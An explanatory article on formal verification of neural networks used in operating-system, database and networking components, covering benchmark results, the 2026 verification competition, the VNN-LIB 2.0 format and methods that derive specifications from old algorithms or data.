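| Storage-latency predictor | "Fast" before a slow read | Every recent pattern of load and delay | Only for reads that reach the drive | Recent reads are inputs, and drives change | Programs that share the drive | About 5 microseconds | Hedging |
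| Cluster scheduler | An illegal task, or a job that never runs | Every set of jobs | No | Harm builds up over many decisions | Users who submit jobs | Milliseconds | First come, first served |
| Congestion controller | A rate that stays too low or crowds out others | Every pattern of delay and loss | No | Harm builds up over many decisions | Other senders on the link | Milliseconds | Cubic |
| Video bitrate | A needless stall or blur | Every mix of buffer and speeds | No | Each choice changes the buffer for the next | Other traffic on the connection | A fraction of a second | Buffer-based rule |
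| Image classifier | A small change alters the label | Images close to each sample | Yes, from a person's label | Usually not at all | Anyone who can alter the picture or the scene | Depends on the use | Often none, or a person |
| ACAS Xu | A dangerous advisory | Blocks of sensor readings | In part | An encounter lasts for many advisories | The other aircraft | About a second | The lookup table that the networks imitate |

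The components differ from one another as much as they differ from image classifiers and aircraft controllers. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, say that correctness is harder to define for computer systems than for vision. That is true for components that choose a bitrate or a sending rate, but not for an index, because its builder can calculate the true position of every stored key.

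All six components have a fallback because each network replaces something that already worked. Image classifiers rarely have one, since no older program names the objects in a photograph nearly as well. ACAS Xu is closer to the learned components in this respect, because its engineers trained the networks to reproduce a lookup table that took up too much memory.

Lin and colleagues also argue that strict safety is needed because computer systems are critical infrastructure. Image models can be critical too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. One such error can kill, while most errors by the six components only cause delays. The reason for special care with these components is more the number of people and programs that depend on them than the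 harm from a typical error.

### The five differences

Lin and colleagues name five features of learned components that verifiers overlook or support poorly: a very large number of rules, monotonicity, requirements that hold with a certain probability, requirements about time, and several models that do one job together. Some of these are only slow to check, and others require a change to the network or the specification first.

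The index in their benchmark has 150,000 rules, which together cover every key. Image verification can need as many rules, but proofs about single pictures never prove anything about all pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this is because usually no one can mathematically define which inputs a network could receive in use.

Requirements that cover every input thus differ in kind from those in image classification, but only in degree from those in aircraft control. The rules for ACAS Xu already cover whole blocks of sensor readings, though not every encounter. In cersyve, another set of test problems, networks are used to certify that a control system is safe, and they must satisfy their rules in every state within stated bounds.

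Monotonicity compares any two inputs, whereas local robustness compares many inputs with one fixed picture. Monotonicity is also required outside computer systems. Networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last, for example, must satisfy it along with two other kinds of rule. All three apply only near recorded measurements, with shifts of 5 to 20%, while a row-count estimator should be monotonic for all queries.

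A Bloom filter is designed to allow some false positives, so its specification sets a permitted rate. Image researchers also report a rate, *certified accuracy*, which is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove local robustness. One CIFAR-10 network used in 2026 labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Both are rates, but users of a Bloom filter accept false positives to save memory, while nobody wants a classifier to be fragile on some pictures.

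Time matters much more in vehicle control than in labeling a single picture. Some tools can already check whether a network steering a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. Congestion control is harder to verify because engineers can write equations for how vehicles move, but not for how every other sender on a shared link will behave. This difference is almost one of kind rather than degree, and a faster verifier would not remove it.

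The recursive model index is the main example of several models acting as one. Its two stages need to be checked together, which most verifiers don't support, but this is a gap in the tools rather than a new kind of requirement. ACAS Xu also uses multiple networks, 45 in total, but the standard test problems check them separately. Four rules apply to every network and six more each apply to a single network, which makes 186 checks.

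The list omits how often a proof must be repeated, which may matter more to operators. An aircraft controller can stay the same for years after approval, but a database changes every day, and each retrained network needs a new proof, which can take hours.

### Small networks with clear inputs

In other ways, learned components are easier to verify than image classifiers because most are small and their inputs have clear meanings. The table compares the benchmark versions of five components with other networks that researchers use to test verifiers.

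| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned index | 33,000 to 66,000 | 1 |
| Congestion controller | 600 to 4,100 | 30 |
| Bitrate selector | 103,000 to 527,000 | 48 |
| Row-count estimator | 103,000 to 25 million | 154 |
| Cluster scheduler | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

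A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier αβ-CROWN proved all 18 rules for VGGNet-16 in 2026, although each picture has 150,528 numbers that could change. But when Chaudhary and colleagues gave it one rule for the original Aurora congestion controller, which has about 1,500 parameters, it had not produced a result after ten minutes. The rules for VGGNet-16 allow only slight changes to a picture, and some change a single pixel. The rule for Aurora covers wide ranges of delay and packet loss over four intervals, which loosens the verifier's bounds and gives it more cases to check.

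This limits the advantage of small networks. Learned components are small, but useful rules about them tend to cover wide ranges.

### Two verifiers on the benchmark networks

Lin and colleagues tested αβ-CROWN and Marabou on their own benchmark. For each combination of network and rule type, they generated ten random cases and gave each verifier 180 seconds per case. They counted a timeout as 180 seconds. αβ-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and Marabou on ordinary processor cores, so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

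| Check | αβ-CROWN, average seconds | Marabou, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion control, single decisions and monotonicity | 2.2 to 3.0 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| Congestion control, sequences of decisions | 2.2 to 4.0 | Could not run |
| Bloom filter | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Bitrate, single decisions | 5.0 to 6.3 | 1.9, smallest network only |
| Bitrate, monotonicity | 6.8 to 8.9 | Could not run |
| Cluster scheduler, two requirements | 9.7 and 26.3 | 10.8 and 180 |
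| Index, smaller network | 3.1 to 73 | 0.6, one specification only |
| Index, larger network | 3.2 to 93 | 1.2, one specification only |
| Row-count estimates | 12 to 150 | Could not run |

αβ-CROWN could run all 37 combinations in the published results and Marabou only 19, mainly because Marabou does not support some of the operations inside the other networks. On one of the scheduler's requirements, Marabou ran out of time in all ten cases. Where both could run, Marabou was often faster, especially on the tiny congestion controllers. Much of αβ-CROWN's two seconds on those is probably the time the program takes to start.

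Lin and colleagues conclude from the results for congestion control and bitrate selection that larger networks take longer. This holds between the two applications, but the largest congestion-control network took no longer than the smallest, despite having nearly seven times as many parameters.

They also conclude that monotonicity is harder to check than a reachability specification. For bitrate networks, αβ-CROWN took about 35 to 50% longer to check monotonicity, a modest increase given that the verifier has to handle two copies of the network. For congestion controllers, the times did not differ consistently.

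True rules took longer to check than false ones. For the smallest congestion controller, αβ-CROWN averaged 3.0 seconds on ten true rules and 2.2 seconds on ten false ones. A verifier has to cover every case to prove that a rule is true, but it can stop at the first counterexample if the rule is false.

The number of rules had the clearest effect on verification time. The index's three specifications are of the same type and differ only in how many rules they contain, yet the slowest took more than 20 times as long to verify as the fastest. Doubling the size of the network added at most 28%. This supports the claim that a very large number of rules is a burden for verifiers.

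Neither verifier could check sequences of decisions by the scheduler or the bitrate networks, because the verifiers didn't support some of the operations involved. So a developer using these versions of the tools could not have proved, for instance, that a video player on a fast connection eventually switches up from the lowest quality.

### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved since then. Every year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares them on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. Ladner and colleagues report the results for July 2026.

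One of the competition's benchmarks, nn4sys, consists of learned components. Two of its 11 networks are indexes, four estimate row counts and five select bitrates. The benchmark has 194 instances, each combining a network, a specification and a time limit. It doesn't cover congestion control, cluster scheduling or Bloom filters. The table shows how many instances each tool solved, alongside its results for the two baselines.

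| Tool | nn4sys (194) | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 images (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 194 | 186 | 160 |
| Vibecheck | 184 | 186 | 158 |
| PyRAT | 163 | 186 | 119 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 | 183 | 137 |
| n2v | 37 | 118 | 32 |
| NNV | 31 | 177 | 105 |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 92 | 33 |
| nnenum | 22 | 183 | – |

The best verifier, αβ-CROWN, can now solve every learned-component instance in the competition. It had some advantage because its team proposed the benchmark with two of the researchers behind NN4SysBench. Vibecheck, a verifier with no such connection, solved 95% of the instances.

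For most other tools, learned components were much harder to verify than ACAS Xu. NNV solved 95% of the ACAS Xu instances but only 16% of those in nn4sys. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier used to show which benchmarks have become too easy, solved 99% of a malware classification benchmark but only 13% of nn4sys. So the complaint that verifiers neglect learned components still applies to many tools, though no longer to the leading ones.

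The tools proved the specification in every nn4sys instance they solved, whereas 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances had a counterexample. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well a verifier detects faults in learned components, since a program that accepted every specification would also have scored 194. It also does not show that such components are usually safe, because the researchers who proposed the benchmark chose the networks and the specifications.

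On a new benchmark, by contrast, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 instances. Judging by its name, the benchmark checks whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. The organisers had not yet published a description of the rules, so it is unclear whether these failures would matter in flight. The failures suggest that a network can pass many safety checks without being monotonic.

### What the new specification format can express

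Verifiers read specifications from files in the VNN-LIB format. The first version could refer to only one network and apply it only once. Its syntax was also loosely defined, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. Cordeiro and colleagues show that a local-robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics needed a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a picture with 792 inputs.

Researchers worked around these limits by changing the network. Lin and colleagues joined two copies of it to check monotonicity. For another benchmark, researchers added connections that carried the inputs through to the output, because the format could not compare inputs with outputs. A team working on power grids built sines and cosines into the network because the format could not express them.

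VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear arithmetic, multiple networks and repeated use of the same network. A specification file describes a counterexample, and the rule holds if the verifier proves that none exists. For monotonicity, the file can now directly describe a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, so users no longer have to join two copies of the network into one.

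The format should also allow checks of both stages of a recursive model index. For each second-stage model, the file would specify a search for a key that the first-stage model routes to it and whose predicted position is too far from the true one. An index with 10,000 second-stage models would need at least 10,000 such searches, but each would involve only two small networks.

Requirements about time still need a fixed number of steps, with the network used once per step. Ladner and colleagues don't list probabilities among the additions, so checking a Bloom filter's error rate would still need a method such as counting the safe cells on a map.

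Every benchmark in the competition's main track also came in the new 2.0 format. Tools could read most of these files and used the older version when a file contained something they didn't support. The second track included some benchmarks written only in the new format, and just 6 of the 13 tools scored points there, so a rule that can be written down may still be hard to verify.

### What a proof leaves out

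Most published proofs about learned components concern simplified versions of the networks. NN4SysBench has two versions of its networks, one with the original designs and one without the operations that verifiers can't handle. The tests and the competition use the simplified version. Lin and colleagues also retrained the networks, and they warn that a violation in their copy doesn't mean the original system is unsafe. A proof about the copy also doesn't show that the original is safe.

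Rounding causes another mismatch. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, and between 134 million and 268 million it can represent only multiples of 16. If an index of 200 million records calculated positions in this format, rounding the final result alone could move a prediction by up to 8 positions, as much as the largest error of the better recursive model index described earlier. LinnOS also converts its parameters to whole numbers after training, so a proof about the network before the conversion would not cover the version in the kernel.

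Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is real. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could fall outside the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a rule while another found a counterexample that existed only because of the tolerance, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's inputs must be within the limits, with no tolerance, and the organisers calculate its output with one fixed program. If the output breaks the rule only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the rule. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed program also rounds.

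Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main track, 8 of the 13 tools at least once gave a wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. αβ-CROWN did so once in 3,373 instances, NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate 955 times, partly because of a late bug in its counterexample output. Vibecheck, which came second overall, made no such errors, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. AI agents could make verifiers take much less work to build, which would increase the need for ways to check their answers.

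A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check unless the verifier also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

Even a correct proof about the right network covers only part of the system. Cordeiro and colleagues describe three steps: ordinary code turns a real problem into numbers, the network processes them, and more code turns the output into an action. In a row-count estimator, the first step scales a year to a number between 0 and 1. If that code still uses last year's range after new data arrive, the network receives the wrong number and the proof doesn't help. Cordeiro and colleagues say programming-language support for verifying such whole systems is only beginning to develop.

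The proof is also useful only if the rule is the right one. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software wrote the original rules for checking it. Learned operating-system, database and networking components have no comparable set of agreed rules, so choosing which rules to prove is partly a matter of judgement.

### Rules taken from the old algorithms

Chaudhary and colleagues tried to make the choice less subjective by deriving rules from the hand-written algorithms that the networks replace. Their program, SpecTRA, uses only recordings of those algorithms' decisions:

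1. It divides the range of possible inputs into small boxes.
2. It keeps the boxes in which it has enough recorded decisions from every old algorithm.
3. Among these, it keeps the boxes in which the algorithms together avoided at least one possible output.
4. It merges neighbouring boxes into larger ones and requires the network to choose an output that one of the algorithms chose there.

For the bitrate network Pensieve, SpecTRA derived 30 rules from the buffer-based rule and MPC in less than 30 seconds. One rule applies when the player has 4 to 5 seconds of buffered video and the last three download times each fall within their own range, all between about 3 and 9 seconds. Pensieve must then pick one of the two lowest of its six bitrates. A developer would probably agree with this rule but be unlikely to think of those exact limits.

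The rules apply to far more of the situations that arise in ordinary use than earlier rules did. In test recordings, they covered 96% of the buffer-based rule's decisions and 59% of MPC's. Rules adapted from those Eliyahu and colleagues wrote by hand covered 1% and 7%, respectively. The specifications in the 2023 verification competition covered none of the recorded decisions, so proving that a network met them would not have shown anything about its behavior in the recorded conditions.

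αβ-CROWN checked the 30 rules on three sizes of Pensieve, which makes 90 checks. It proved 8, found counterexamples to 70 and ran out of time on 12. That sounds alarming, but in the test recordings, the same networks followed the rules in 97 to 99% of the decisions that the rules covered. Most of the violations are therefore probably rare in use. Some are still serious. In one, the player had a single chunk left in its buffer after a slow download, and Pensieve picked the highest bitrate. The buffer-based rule would have picked the lowest.

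SpecTRA produced only one rule for Aurora, using recordings of Cubic and BBR. The rule requires the sending rate to change, by any amount, under a wide range of conditions. This is nearly worthless as a safety requirement because a controller that speeds up during heavy congestion satisfies it. αβ-CROWN also could not prove or disprove that Aurora follows the rule in ten minutes.

The old algorithms don't always follow the rules either. On the test recordings, MPC broke them in 13% of the covered decisions and Cubic in 21%. A learned component is also meant to outperform the old one, which sometimes requires making different decisions. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the rules as guidance, not strict requirements. Relying on recordings is a further weakness, because learned components often fail in conditions unlike the recorded ones.

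### Rules taken from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) needs no old algorithm. It trains a decision tree on examples with known outcomes. Each path through the tree leads to a box of similar inputs, and the outcomes in that box set the permitted outputs. The method works only where known outcomes are available. The researchers tested it on an artificial puzzle and three tasks in networking and security, none of which is among the six components covered here.

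People had written rules for only one of these tasks, predicting a mobile connection's throughput from its last four measurements. Under their rules, the prediction should continue a steady rise or fall.

| Source of the rules | Test data covered | Covered data that obey the rules | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 90% | 54.2% |
| Decision tree | Over 99.9% | 72% | 83.6% |
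| Even grid of boxes | 99.6% | 78% | 87.2% |

The decision tree's combined score was 54% higher than that of the hand-written rules, mainly because its rules covered far more of the data. But its rules were less accurate. 28% of the real measurements broke them, so even a network that predicted every measurement perfectly would fail the specification that often. Such a rule could still be useful as a warning sign, and in one case it helped reveal that a network had predicted a sharp fall after a steady rise.

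A simple grid did better than the decision tree on this task, but it is practical only for a few inputs. The intrusion-detection task has 78 inputs, so a grid with ten divisions per input would need 10⁷⁸ boxes, and the grid program had not finished after six hours. The tree scored 99.98% on that task but 60.4% on one with 4,096 inputs, and people could not write rules for either task.

Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each rule. If a rule's measured accuracy on N examples is â, its true accuracy is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no lower than:

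â − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the subtracted term is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% guarantees at least 96.45%. The calculation assumes that the examples did not influence the choice of the rule, but AutoSpec derives its rules from those same examples. The definition of accuracy also counts every example outside the rule's box as correct, so a rule that covers 1% of the data and is wrong every time would have an accuracy of 99%.
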